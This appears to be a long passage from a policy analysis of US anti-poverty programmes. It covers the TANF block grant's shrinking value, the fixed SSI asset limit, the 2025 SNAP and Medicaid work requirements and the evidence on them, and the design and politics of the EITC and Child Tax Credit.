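Under AFDC, the federal government matched state spending without limit. It now pays the states a fixed total of about $16.4 billion a year, based on what it spent in the early to mid-1990s. As a result, states gain more by denying benefits. If the federal government covered 60% of the cost, a state that cut $100 of AFDC benefits saved $40 of its own money. Under the block grant, it keeps the whole $100 and can spend it on any of the law's other purposes. States must also spend at least 75% of what they spent in 1994, or 80% if they miss their work targets, but neither this minimum nor the federal grant rises with prices.

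Federal law also sets a work participation rate, the share of families that a state must have in approved activities. The nominal targets are 50% of all families and 90% of two-parent families. To count, a family must usually take part for 30 hours a week, or 20 for a single parent with a child under six. States decide what each recipient must do, but they must sanction people who refuse and may stop the children's payment as well.

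Each state's target falls as its caseload falls, whatever the reason. A state whose caseload had fallen by 30% needed only 20% of families in work activities. Robert Rector of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who helped design the law, defended this credit, arguing that "the real effect of a work program is to reduce the caseload". By 2023, 40 states had a target of zero. Congress has twice moved forward the base year from which caseload reductions are measured, most recently to 2015, but federal officials still expected 37 states to have a zero target in 2026.

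A family with an adult recipient can receive federally funded assistance for at most 60 months in total, with exceptions for hardship. Arizona and Arkansas set the limit at 12 months.

### Thirty years of the block grant

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and Lower-Basch.

| | 1990s | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Families receiving cash | 5.1 million (March 1994) | under 924,000 (December 2025) |
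| Eligible families that received it | 84% (1995) | 22% (2023) |
| Spending on cash aid, in 2025 dollars | nearly $28 billion (1997) | $8.4 billion (2024) |
| Cash as a share of programme spending | 71% (1997) | 22% (2024) |
| Purchasing power of federal funding | 100% (1995) | about 50% |

According to a study that Lower-Basch cites, real spending on cash aid fell by 78% between 1993 and 2016, from $34.3 billion to $7.4 billion. Lower participation among families poor enough to qualify accounted for 52% of the drop, or about $14 billion. Lower real benefits accounted for 27%, and a fall in the number of families in need for only 21%.

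The conditions had most of their effect by reducing participation. Of the cases that states closed in 2024, 34% ended because of sanctions or other failures to comply, such as a missed appointment or document, 14% because parents found jobs, and less than 3% because of time limits. Many other families never had a case opened. A 2008 survey found that 20 states required people to complete a job search, which typically took about ten days, before they would consider an application. The work rules don't account for the entire 52%, because low benefits also discourage people from applying and the block grant gave states a financial reason to deter applicants.

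Inflation reduced the value of benefits for the families who still received them. States set their own benefit levels, and 14 pay no more than they did in 1996, before adjusting for inflation. The median state maximum for a parent with two children was $549 a month in 2023, or 26% of the poverty line. Benefits had been losing value since the 1970s, but the 1996 law made the decline harder to reverse. Kentucky doubled its maximum to $524 in March 2023. More families then enrolled while the federal grant stayed the same, and the state cut the maximum to $341 in November 2025.

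The fixed grant also preserved old differences between states and was not adjusted for population growth. Texas now gets $358 for each poor child and Vermont $4,420, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026). The original funding expired in 2002, and Congress has had to renew it ever since, almost always at the same amount. Congress therefore had many chances to correct the grant, which makes this drift harder to excuse than that of a threshold everyone has forgotten.

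Other block grants have also lost value. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours stronger anti-poverty programmes, examined 15 of them in *History Shows That Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines* and found that 11 had shrunk after inflation since their creation. The main child care grant nearly quadrupled in real terms over a similar period, so a block grant can grow if legislators keep voting for it.

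Converting programme funds to other uses took money that might have offset inflation. In 2024 states spent 17% of the funds on child care, 10.9% on refundable tax credits and 9.2% on preschool, according to *TANF 101* (Lower-Basch and Burnside, 2026). Spending on the tax credits grew as cash aid shrank. Much of this money helped poor families, particularly those with a job, but some replaced what states would have spent anyway, freeing their budgets for tax cuts or roads. Arizona put 69.3% of its funds into child welfare services. States also had about $8 billion unspent.

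Hacker used the 1996 reform as his example of open revision, and the law itself fits that description. But it also made the later drift and conversion possible, by fixing the grant in dollars and letting states spend it on almost anything related to the law's goals. Congress barred federal officials from regulating states' conduct beyond what the law expressly allowed.

The reform's drawbacks became clear when jobs disappeared. Unemployment reached 10% in the recession that began in December 2007, yet the number of families on TANF grew by just 15.6%, while the food stamp rolls roughly doubled. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Lower-Basch cites, found that 4.8% of recipients found a job each month when unemployment was above 6%, compared with 8.6% when it was lower. Yet sanctions accounted for 18% of families leaving the programme when unemployment was high, compared with 6% when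 it was lower.

### The case for the reform, and the reply

Defenders of the law point to the years just after it passed. Employment among single mothers with no more than a high school education rose by 16 percentage points between 1993 and 2000. Child poverty measured before taxes and benefits fell by about 8.5 percentage points, with roughly two-thirds of the fall after August 1996. These families were earning more, as the reformers had predicted.

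They also have experimental evidence. A random-assignment evaluation of 11 mandatory work programmes in the mid-1990s found that the programmes raised employment by about five percentage points over five years. The CBO concluded in 2022 that work requirements had increased employment among TANF recipients substantially in their first year and less in later years.

Critics such as Lower-Basch answer that much else changed in the same years. Unemployment stayed at or below 5% from May 1997 to September 2001. Congress had enlarged the tax credit for low-paid workers in 1993 and then spent far more on child care. The CBO attributed most of the rise in single mothers' employment to these other policies. Employment among less-educated single mothers fell after 2000 and has not regained its peak.

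The experiments also support the 1996 law less than they first seem to. About three-quarters of the control group found jobs without any requirement. Participants' average income hardly changed, because they lost about as much in benefits as they gained in pay. Many states later stopped the whole family's benefit, which none of the sites had done. In Kansas, which adopted some of the strictest rules in the country after 2011, about 71% of parents leaving TANF had worked in the year before they left, and about the same share worked in the year after.

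Child poverty after taxes and benefits continued to fall, from 27.9% in 1993 to 11.4% in 2019, but by then cash welfare contributed little to the decline, and tax credits and food aid contributed much more. The losses were among the poorest. In survey data corrected for under-reported benefits, the share of children in single-mother families living below half the poverty line rose from 5.4% in 1995 to 7.4% in 2005. AFDC lifted 2.8 million children above that line in 1995, while TANF lifted 300,000 in 2016.

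Work conditions probably moved some mothers into jobs sooner, but they did not raise average incomes, and they left families without earnings much less protected. Almost all the evidence for the employment gains comes from a period when the labour market was strong, yet Congress has extended similar rules to food stamps and Medicaid.

### An asset limit that nobody changed

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), one part of Nixon's welfare bill, did become law in 1972. It pays federal cash to poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled, and it has no work requirement. Since 1989, recipients have been allowed no more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets, or $3,000 for a couple. A home and usually one car do not count.

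Prices have risen to more than two and a half times their 1989 level, so the $2,000 limit now buys what about $750 bought then. Savings of $1,000 were well within the limit in 1989, but the same purchasing power today is over $2,600, enough to stop the payment. The benefit rises with prices every year, and its maximum went from $368 a month in 1989 to $994 in 2026. A recipient could save more than five months of benefits in 1989 without losing eligibility and can now save two.

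Inflation alone has tightened the asset test, because Congress indexed the payment but not the limit. Members of both parties have proposed raising the limit for an individual to $10,000, but it remains $2,000.

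## Work requirements in food stamps and Medicaid

Congress tightened the conditions on food stamps and Medicaid through legislation, whereas it let inflation tighten the SSI asset limit. The food stamp programme, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), gives about 36 million people money for groceries on a payment card. Medicaid covered 82 million people in 2025. Neither pays cash, but both show what happens when a legislature adds a work condition to a benefit that people already receive.

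### The rules since 2025

In 1996, the law that ended the right to cash welfare also attached a strict work condition to food stamps. Adults aged 18 to 49 without dependents could get only three months of benefits in three years unless they worked, trained or volunteered for at least 80 hours a month. A much weaker rule from the 1970s still requires many other recipients to register for work and not to quit or refuse a job. A 2023 law raised the upper age for the three-month limit to 54 but exempted veterans, homeless people and young adults who had left foster care (Bauer and East, *A primer on SNAP work requirements*, 2026).

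The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, ended those three exemptions. It also raised the maximum age to 64 and extended the time limit to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older.

The 2025 law created Medicaid's first national work requirement. It applies to the roughly 20 million adults who qualify through the programme's expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The table compares the food stamp and Medicaid rules, using Bauer and East's primer and *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. Both rules exempt people who are pregnant or medically unfit for work.

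| | SNAP three-month limit | Medicaid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Adults aged 18 to 64 without a child under 14 | Adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group without a child under 14 |
| Monthly requirement | 80 hours of work, training or community service | The same 80 hours, or half-time study, or income of $580 |
| When the state checks | Every month | At application and at each renewal |
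| Penalty | No benefits after three short months in three years | Refusal or removal, with a right to reapply at any time |
| Exception where jobs are scarce | Areas with unemployment above 10% | Counties with unemployment of at least 8% or 1.5 times the national rate, if the state chooses |

The $580 is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, so someone earning $15 an hour can meet the Medicaid rule by working 39 hours.

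States must apply the Medicaid work requirement by 1 January 2027, but in November 2026 the administration offered them a delay. States that accept may check people's hours until 1 July 2027 without denying or ending anyone's coverage, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). States have until 11 December to decide. About a dozen have said they will take the extra time, while Iowa has declined it and will start on 1 December. CMS expects the rule to reduce enrolment by 2.3 million in 2027 and by more than 3 million a year after that, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects that between 4.9 million and 10.1 million people will lose coverage in 2028.

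### A month of proving hours

A hypothetical home care worker is 57, has no children at home and earns $10 an hour for 20 hours a week. Before the 2025 law, her age exempted her from SNAP's three-month limit. Now she has to show the state each month that she worked at least 80 hours. She normally works about 86 hours a month and can prove it with her pay stubs.

One month, her client spends a week in hospital, so she works only 66 hours. She uses the free week to look for a second job, but SNAP does not count job search. She could make up the missing 14 hours by volunteering at a food bank, if she knows the rule, finds a place before the month ends and gets written proof. Otherwise, unless a caseworker excuses the missing hours, the state counts the month against her. If that happens three times within three years, she loses her food aid.

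So far she has not had to meet a separate Medicaid work requirement, because Medicaid exempts SNAP recipients who are subject to that program's work rules. She loses the exemption when her food aid stops. At her next renewal, the state checks one or more recent months. She earned $660 in a month when she worked 66 hours, which is enough to pass Medicaid's test even though that month failed SNAP's. If the state cannot find her wages in its own data, it sends a notice giving her 30 days to respond. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that enrollees may generally vouch for themselves only once during a period of continuous coverage, and after that must supply documents.

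Lee Bowes, head of the job-placement company America Works, described a care worker who lost a week's pay while her client was in hospital and then lost her food aid (Castro 2026, *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*).

Irregular hours are common among the childless adults likely to face the old SNAP rule. Bauer and East report that about half of them worked in a month when they received benefits, and three-quarters worked within a year. Low-paid workers have the least stable hours and are more likely than other workers to say their employer chose the changes. Many people who have a job therefore fail a monthly test.

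### Virginia's natural experiment

Virginia stopped enforcing the three-month limit during the recession and brought it back in October 2013. At that time, the limit stopped applying when a recipient turned 50. People just under and just over 50 are otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference between them after October 2013 is probably due to the rule. Gray, Leive and colleagues (2021) used this cutoff in *Employed in a SNAP?*, linking the state's food stamp records to the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. They measured the outcome after 18 months and left out people who turned 50 during that period, since the rule had applied to them for only part of it.

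The work requirement reduced food stamp participation by 53% among the adults it covered. Among people already receiving food stamps when Virginia reinstated the requirement, about 63% of those just over the age limit of 50 were still receiving them 18 months later, compared with 40% of those just under it. The same comparison for 2011 to 2013, when Virginia didn't enforce the requirement for anyone, showed no gap at age 50.

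The work requirement had no detectable effect on employment. Only 17% of the Virginians subject to it had a job in the wage records when it was reinstated, so employment had plenty of room to rise, but the estimates rule out an average increase of more than 3.5 percentage points. Some estimates suggested higher earnings for people near an eligibility threshold. Households that left the programme typically lost $189 a month, about two-thirds of their gross income.

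Other studies have found smaller falls in participation. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used linked records from five states and found a 7% reduction, also with no increase in work. Gray and colleagues list several survey-based estimates of 10% to 15%, and suggest that surveys understate the effect because they include many people who would never have claimed food stamps. This explanation cannot account for the five-state result, which also came from administrative records, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

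The evidence on employment varies more than these two studies suggest. One of the survey papers that Gray and colleagues review found a gain of 1.5% to 1.8%, while others found no effect. *SNAP and Employment*, a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the employment findings as mixed and the fall in participation as more consistent. If the rule does increase employment among recipients, the increase is far smaller than the number of people it removes from the program.

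### How much of the effect is paperwork

People may leave a benefit programme because they cannot find enough work or because they cannot prove that they worked enough. Cook and East (2024), in *The Disenrollment and Labor Supply Effects of SNAP Work Requirements*, separated these causes by studying a requirement that people can meet without a job. In one state in the mountain-plains region, a parent whose youngest child has turned six can be referred to a compulsory training programme, which requires 48 contacts with employers over three months and some online courses.

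The state reviews most families' eligibility every six months. Cook and East compared families whose child turned six shortly before a review with those whose child turned six shortly after it. Referral to the programme cut the share of parents receiving SNAP by 57% over the following six months. The children stayed eligible, but the household's total benefit fell by 23%. Employment and earnings did not change detectably.

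Parents with the lowest previous earnings lost the most, while those with the highest avoided any loss by getting exemptions. Difficulty finding care for a young child may also have stopped some parents from finishing the programme, so paperwork may not explain all of the 57%. But a lack of jobs cannot explain it. The older, weaker requirement to register for work had little effect by comparison. In four states that supplied figures, at most 1% of the people subject to it were ever sanctioned.

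States also need more staff and money to administer the rules. Oregon expects the wider SNAP rule to require more than 76,000 extra staff hours, about 65,000 of them for checking documents, according to the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group (FRAC, 2026). Michigan's budget proposal includes 589 full-time positions and $104 million for the SNAP and Medicaid rules together.

### Medicaid in Arkansas and Georgia

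The first Trump administration let 13 states add work conditions to Medicaid as experiments, but Arkansas was the only one to enforce them before the courts and the Biden administration intervened. Its rule began in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage in the ten months before a federal judge suspended it.

Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas, which had a work requirement, and in other southern states that did not. In the age group affected, the share without insurance rose in Arkansas but employment did not. Most people targeted by the rule already met it or qualified for an exemption, so they mainly had to report what they were already doing. This explains why many lost cover but few changed their behaviour. The survey took place only months after the rule began, so it could have missed a slower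 effect on employment.

Georgia's programme, Pathways to Coverage, began in July 2023 after a court overturned the federal government's refusal to allow it. It offers Medicaid to poor adults who did not previously qualify, if they can show 80 hours of qualifying activity a month. Nobody had cover to lose when it started, so the condition works mainly by keeping people out. The state projected about 25,000 enrolments in the first year and got fewer than 5,000. People who never apply are not counted as removals, so this kind of condition is harder to criticise than one that ends existing benefits.

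CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the text of the new national rule, concludes from the early state programmes that whether people know about the requirement, how complex it is and how easy it is to report can all affect compliance. It tells states to check their own data before asking enrollees for documents. This should spare many people with ordinary wages the paperwork, but data on volunteering, cash jobs and informal care is much scarcer.

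### Why millions of people have left SNAP

SNAP participation fell 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Tracker* puts the loss since July 2025 at 5.7 million people. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the law to reduce participation by about 2.4 million people in a typical month.

The economy does not explain the fall, because unemployment stayed at around 4%. By contrast, after the Great Recession it took more than three years of recovery for participation to drop by 3 million, according to CBPP's *Post-Megabill Drop in SNAP Participation Is Steepest in Decades*. The closest parallel is 1997, when participation fell by 9.4% in six months, just after the previous round of work rules and cuts.

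The new work rules came too late to cause most of the early losses. The government ended the old exceptions for areas with few jobs on 2 November 2025, and people newly subject to the limit began losing benefits in early 2026, according to a timeline from the food-bank network Feeding America. By January 2026 participation had fallen by more than 3 million, over half the total decline so far. Children account for 42% of the decline in the 29 states with figures. The work rule does not apply to children, and a parent who breaks it loses only their own share of the benefit. Some parents may have stopped renewing for the whole family, but the rule alone is unlikely to have removed so many children.

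States have a financial reason to tighten checks across the food stamp program, because they are taking on more of its cost. Since October 2026 they have paid 75% of administrative costs instead of 50%. From October 2027 most will also pay between 5% and 15% of the benefits, which the federal government has always covered in full. A state's share depends on its payment error rate, the proportion of benefits it pays incorrectly, in the 2025 or 2026 budget year. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe between $100 million and $300 million a year. States therefore had a strong incentive to cut errors during the months when participation fell. Illinois and Georgia now make most households prove their eligibility twice as often. In Arizona, where participation fell by 43% between July 2025 and October 2026, officials blamed the state's difficulties in putting the new requirements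 in place.

The law also ended eligibility for many immigrants in the country legally, including refugees and asylum seekers. They are a much smaller group than the adults facing the new work rule, so their loss of eligibility probably explains only a small part of the fall.

The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP, says no single policy is responsible for the decline in recipients. A spokesperson told Newsweek that the number changes constantly and that several states saw declines well before the law passed. CBPP, which opposes the law, agrees that the decline started earlier but finds that it sped up afterwards in almost all states. The spokesperson also said the government had not cut funding, because SNAP is an entitlement. That is legally correct, but the evidence from Virginia and the mountain-plains state shows that many people can drop out when a state asks for more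 proof.

The timing of the drop in food stamp enrollment and the losses among children suggest that, up to early 2026, tighter administration by states caused more of the drop than the work rules did. The share due to work rules has probably grown since then, as more people use up the three months of benefits they can get without meeting those rules.

### Exceptions for places without jobs

A work condition makes little sense where there are no jobs, so the 1996 Congress let states ask USDA to waive the three-month limit in any area where unemployment exceeded 10% or where there were too few jobs for the people affected. According to FRAC, John Kasich, one of the Republicans behind the limit, stressed in the House debate that it was based on the assumption that jobs would be available.

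For almost thirty years, states could get food stamp work requirements waived in areas short of jobs. An area could qualify if its unemployment rate over two years was 20% above the national average, if the share of its population in work was low and falling, or if there was evidence of too few jobs in declining industries. In the spring of 2025, three states and the District of Columbia had waivers covering their whole territory, and 25 states had them for some areas.

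In the last two recessions Congress went further and suspended the limit nationwide. The first suspension ran from February 2009 to September 2010. After it ended, many states still qualified for waivers through the end of 2013 because their unemployed residents were receiving emergency federal benefits. The second suspension began in April 2020 and depended on the official public health emergency instead of the job market, so it continued until June 2023, long after most jobs had returned. The three-month count then restarted, and the first recipients lost benefits in October 2023.

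The first Trump administration tried to narrow the waivers by regulation in 2019. A federal court blocked the change in March 2020, as the pandemic was destroying jobs, and struck it down that October. The 2025 law went further than the regulation, limiting waivers outside Alaska and Hawaii to areas with unemployment above 10%. In a 2025 memorandum to state agencies, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, USDA ended the remaining waivers granted for a lack of jobs and urged states not to seek new ones. According to CBPP's *Many Low-Income People Will Soon Begin to Lose Food Assistance*, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the old criteria would have protected roughly 1 million people.

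An unemployment threshold of 10% is very high. The recession that began in December 2007 only just pushed the national rate to that level, so many badly hit areas would have stayed below it. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work. Suppose an area has 950 people in jobs and 50 looking for one, an unemployment rate of 5%. Employers automate 200 of the jobs, and 170 of the people who lose them stop searching because there is nothing to apply for. The official rate is now 9.6%, with 80 people unemployed in a labour force of 830. The area does not qualify, although it has lost about a fifth of its jobs. The old rules on the share of people in work and on declining industries could have covered this case.

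Medicaid's exception starts at a lower unemployment rate, 8%, and could cover much of the country in a deep recession. But each state decides whether to offer it, and a state that wants to save money can decline. Congress could also suspend either work requirement, as it did for SNAP in 2009 and 2020. Both times it acted during a clear national emergency. If jobs disappeared slowly and unevenly across regions and occupations, there would be no obvious moment to act.

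### The case for work rules

Supporters of the rules argue first that fairness requires people who can contribute to do so in return for help that others pay for. In April 2025, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told states that able-bodied adults without dependents should have to work for SNAP (Ballotpedia, 2025). CMS writes that for such adults Medicaid should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout".

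Employment studies cannot refute a view about what people owe each other, but the rules can be judged by that view, and they fit it poorly. Someone who spends 80 hours a month applying for jobs is trying to contribute, yet SNAP treats that month like one spent doing nothing. A care worker with 66 paid hours has contributed too. In Arkansas, most of the people targeted already met the requirement or had a recognised reason not to.

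The strongest reply is that people can meet the requirement even where unemployment is high, because volunteering and training count, as USDA's memorandum argues. If so, a work condition could remain after the jobs disappear, as a duty to perform unpaid service. That would satisfy the demand for reciprocity, but only if there were enough places. States do not have to offer a training place to everyone facing the three-month limit, and most voluntary programmes cover only part of the state or provide fewer than 20 hours a week.

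Of the arguments for work requirements, the claim that they raise employment has the most evidence against it. The mandatory programmes for welfare mothers in the 1990s did raise employment, but they gave participants help finding work. The SNAP time limit can end benefits for someone who was never offered any help. CMS also argues that work improves health, but says part of the link exists because healthier people find it easier to hold a job.

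Food aid may help people return to work. Bauer and East describe research by Cook and East on applicants whom a state had randomly assigned to caseworkers, some more helpful than others. Among people who had worked before applying, an estimated 73% would be employed three years later if they received SNAP, compared with 34% if they did not. Many had applied after a layoff, a divorce or the birth of a child, with almost no savings.

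Economists also argue that work conditions can direct money to those who need it most by persuading people with better options to leave. In Virginia, the rule had the opposite effect. It cut participation by 56% among homeless recipients and 36% among others, and people with no earnings left at higher rates than people with some. Recipients with a history of disability fared better, since many could claim an exemption. *Screening Out the Needy* also found that the rule mostly removed people with low incomes, and calculated that its social costs exceeded the budget savings.

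The argument from public support has the strongest basis. Polls generally find that most Americans favour work requirements, although support drops when respondents hear that people who already work could lose benefits over paperwork. Congress has broadened the SNAP work requirement twice in three years, once as part of a deal with a Democratic president to raise the debt limit.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to reverse the 2025 changes. President Trump can veto a repeal, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

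## The Earned Income Tax Credit and the Child Tax Credit

Much of the federal cash that American parents receive comes through the income tax, and it too depends on work. The Child Tax Credit cost $118 billion in 2022, about 14 times what states paid out in cash welfare in 2024. Under both this credit and the older Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a parent with no earnings gets nothing and the amount rises with pay, without a caseworker having to check hours. Congress removed the earnings requirement from the Child Tax Credit for 2021 only.

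### Spending through the tax code

A tax expenditure is public support that the government delivers by reducing someone's tax. The political scientist Christopher Howard, in *Tax Expenditures*, compares two families who each earn $75,000 and spend the same on housing. One rents, and the other owes less tax because it can deduct its mortgage interest. The effect is the same as if the government had taxed both equally and then sent the homeowner a cheque.

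An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a family that owes no tax, but a refundable credit pays the unused part in cash. If a family owes $500 in tax and qualifies for a $2,000 credit, an ordinary credit saves it $500, while a refundable one also pays it $1,500.

Howard called this system the hidden welfare state, and its politics differ from those of ordinary spending. Alaska's legislature must approve money for the dividend every year, which allowed a governor to halve it. A tax expenditure continues without yearly approval until Congress votes to remove it, which rarely happens. The committees that write tax law also design these benefits, and their staff have little expertise in social policy.

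Both parties can support paying benefits through tax credits. In *Welfare for the Wealthy*, Faricy finds that Democrats and Republicans both increase social spending but use different tools. A credit costs the treasury as much as a cheque of the same size, but a politician who opposes bigger government can present it as a tax cut.

Many recipients do not think of it as government help either. In *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, Mettler and Koch (2012) analysed a survey that first asked people whether they had ever used a government social program, and 57% of respondents said they had not. When the interviewers then asked about 21 specific policies, 96% of those who had said no said they had used at least one.

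Mettler's survey covered 1,400 Americans, according to Washington Monthly's *Middle class welfare state is invisible by design* (2012). Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reports that 47% of the EITC recipients surveyed said they had used no government social programme, compared with 60% of people who had deducted mortgage interest and 25% of food stamp recipients.

But 44% of Social Security recipients said the same, although the government pays them directly. Some respondents probably took "government social program" to mean welfare for the poor, so delivery through the tax code can't be the whole explanation. Mettler and Koch allow for this and still find that using direct programmes makes people more aware of the government's help, while using tax breaks does not. Low visibility probably protects a credit from attack, but may also leave it with few defenders.

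### A work condition inside the formula

The EITC began as an alternative to President Nixon's guaranteed income for families. Russell Long, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, objected that Nixon's plan paid the most to people without earnings (Crandall-Hollick, 2022, *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)*). Long proposed a "work bonus" that would pay more to people who worked more. The Senate passed it in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and the House agreed in 1975, during a recession. The first credit was 10% of earnings up to $4,000, so it paid at most $400. An early version of the bill would have made states cut cash welfare by the total their residents gained from the credit.

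A family with no earnings received the largest payment under the negative income tax that the government tested in the same years, but such a family gets nothing from the EITC. Under the 2026 amounts in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), the credit for a single parent of two works as follows.

1. On earnings up to $18,290, the credit is 40% of earnings. This is the phase-in.
2. Between $18,290 and $23,890, the credit stays at its maximum of $7,316.
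3. Above $23,890, it falls by about 21 cents for each extra dollar and reaches zero at $58,629.

The EITC's work condition is in its phase-in, where the credit rises with earnings. If this parent earns $12,000 and then loses a week's pay of $200, the credit falls by $80. Under the SNAP time limit, an adult who goes a week without work can fail the work requirement for the whole month. The EITC also requires far less proof of work than SNAP does, because the tax agency can compare most wages with what employers report.

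Food stamp work rules exempt people who are medically unfit for work, but a parent who earns nothing gets no EITC, whether because of illness, a closed factory or a decision not to work. During the pandemic, Congress let people calculate their 2020 and 2021 credits from their 2019 earnings if those were higher, as it had after some earlier disasters. Such a rule protects people whose earnings will recover, but it can't support someone whose occupation has disappeared.

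The Earned Income Tax Credit imposes a lighter administrative burden than food stamps. In a sample of electronically filed returns from 1994, the tax agency found that 29% claimed too much and judged about 13% of all the returns to be intentional overclaims. Congress responded in 1996 and 1997 by requiring work-authorised Social Security numbers for parents and children, and by barring people from the credit for two years after a reckless claim and ten after a fraudulent one. A 2015 law requires the agency to hold refunds that include the credit until 15 February, which gives it time to check wages.

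Congress enlarged the EITC while cash welfare was shrinking. It had first enacted the credit for one year, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 1978. Since 1987 the credit's amounts have risen automatically with prices. Laws passed in 1990 and 1993 raised it, especially for families with two or more children, and a 2009 increase for larger families became permanent in 2015 as part of a wider tax deal. In 2019 prices, the maximum credit rose from about $950 in 1975 to $5,828 in 2019 for a family with two children. The credit for workers without children is still very small, at most $664 in 2026.

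In 1989 the Wall Street Journal reported that the EITC had become the favoured anti-poverty tool of politicians as far apart as the Republican vice president, Dan Quayle, and the liberal Democrat Tom Downey. The credit rewarded work and needed no new agency. A guaranteed income had failed twice in the Senate, but conservatives and liberals could agree on a payment that required earnings.

### One year without the work condition

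Congress created the Child Tax Credit in 1997, mainly to cut taxes for families that owed them. It was worth $400 per child in 1998, and the poorest families generally could not get a refund, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Addressing Affordability Through the Child Tax Credit*. A 2001 law made it refundable for more families, but only on earnings above $10,000. The 2017 tax law doubled the maximum to $2,000 and more than tripled the income at which the credit starts to fall.

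The Child Tax Credit favoured parents with comfortable incomes. Estimates for 2022 in the Congressional Research Service's *The Child Tax Credit* (2025) put the average credit at $3,010 for parents with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. Parents with incomes under $10,000 got $270 on average, and half of them got nothing.

The American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law passed in March 2021 without Republican votes, changed this for one year. It raised the credit to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child up to 17. It abolished the phase-in, so a parent with no income qualified for the full amount. The government paid half in advance, in monthly instalments of up to $300 per child from July to December. The payment was unconditional apart from an income test, which reduced the increase for single parents with incomes above $112,500 and couples above $150,000.

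Child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits. Other pandemic aid, including one-off stimulus payments, also reached families in 2021. The bureau's researchers calculated that without the larger Child Tax Credit the 2021 rate would have been about 8%, so the expansion accounts for more than half of that year's fall. The end of the stimulus payments and higher prices also contributed to the 2022 increase. CLASP's *10 Things to Know About the Child Tax Credit* describes a survey in which parents reported spending the monthly payments on groceries, bills, rent and activities for their children.

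The evidence on work is harder to interpret. Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues compared employment among adults with and without children before and after the monthly payments began, and found no clear effect. But the payments lasted six months, and few people would give up a job for that. Parents also knew the money might stop, and the labour market was recovering from the pandemic. The study is good evidence that the temporary payments did not drive parents out of work, but weak evidence about how permanent payments would affect employment.

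In 2021, Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and two other economists estimated the effect of making the new credit permanent. They reasoned that the old credit rewarded parents with about $2,000 per child for taking a job, and that the new one removed this reward by paying the same to parents who didn't work. Using standard estimates of how strongly people respond to such rewards, they predicted that 1.5 million working parents, or 2.6%, would stop working. As a result, child poverty would fall by 22% instead of 34%. A National Academies panel had earlier projected that a child allowance would lead only about 150,000 people to leave work, but its projection left out the loss of this reward.

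The dispute therefore depends on how many people take jobs because of a credit, and much of the evidence comes from the EITC. CBPP's *EITC and Child Tax Credit Promote Work, Reduce Poverty* attributes as much of the rise in single mothers' employment to the EITC expansions of the 1990s as to that decade's welfare changes. The economist Henrik Kleven re-examined every major EITC expansion and found a clear rise in employment only after the one in 1993, when welfare reform and a strong economy were also drawing mothers into work. If Kleven is right, the EITC's benefit to employment and the predicted harm from the 2021 credit are both smaller than many economists have assumed. No nationwide American test has lasted long enough to settle the question.

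### Why the payments stopped

The 2021 expansion of the Child Tax Credit applied to that tax year only, partly because a permanent one would have cost roughly $100 billion a year. Its supporters expected Congress to find it hard to take the money away. In November 2021 the House passed a bill that would have extended the expansion for another year. The bill needed the votes of all 50 Democrats in the Senate. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, wanted a work requirement for parents and a lower income limit, and also worried about the bill's cost and inflation. He refused to support it in December, the same month the last monthly payment went out.

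The expanded Child Tax Credit's end date removed the main protection a tax expenditure normally has, because opponents could let the expansion lapse by withholding one vote. The older credit, with its phase-in, then came back automatically.

The missing work condition made the monthly payments harder to save, but it was not the only obstacle. Manchin's demand and the history of the EITC, which also began as a one-year measure and became permanent, both suggest the condition mattered. However, the same 2021 law nearly tripled the EITC for workers without children, again for one year, and that increase also expired, even though it required earnings and 41 senators asked President Biden to make it permanent. Cost and the lack of Republican support would have endangered any large expansion that year.

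### The current rules and a lost job

The 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the 2017 version of the Child Tax Credit permanent and raised the maximum to $2,200 per child under 17. Refunds equal 15% of earnings above $2,500, up to $1,700 per child. The credit starts to fall at an income of $200,000 for a single parent and $400,000 for a couple. The law also added a condition that at least one parent must have a Social Security number.

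The Child Tax Credit's maximum and its refundable part now rise with prices, in steps of $100. ABC News' *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (2026) reports that they will be $2,300 and $1,800 for 2027. The $2,500 earnings threshold stays fixed, so inflation slightly loosens the work condition each year, whereas it has made the SSI asset limit stricter.

A single parent with two children needs to earn $34,200 to get the full Child Tax Credit, according to ITEP's *The Child Tax Credit Leaves Out Millions of Children in 2026*. CBPP's *The Child Tax Credit* estimates that 19 million children get less than the full amount, or nothing, because their parents earn too little.

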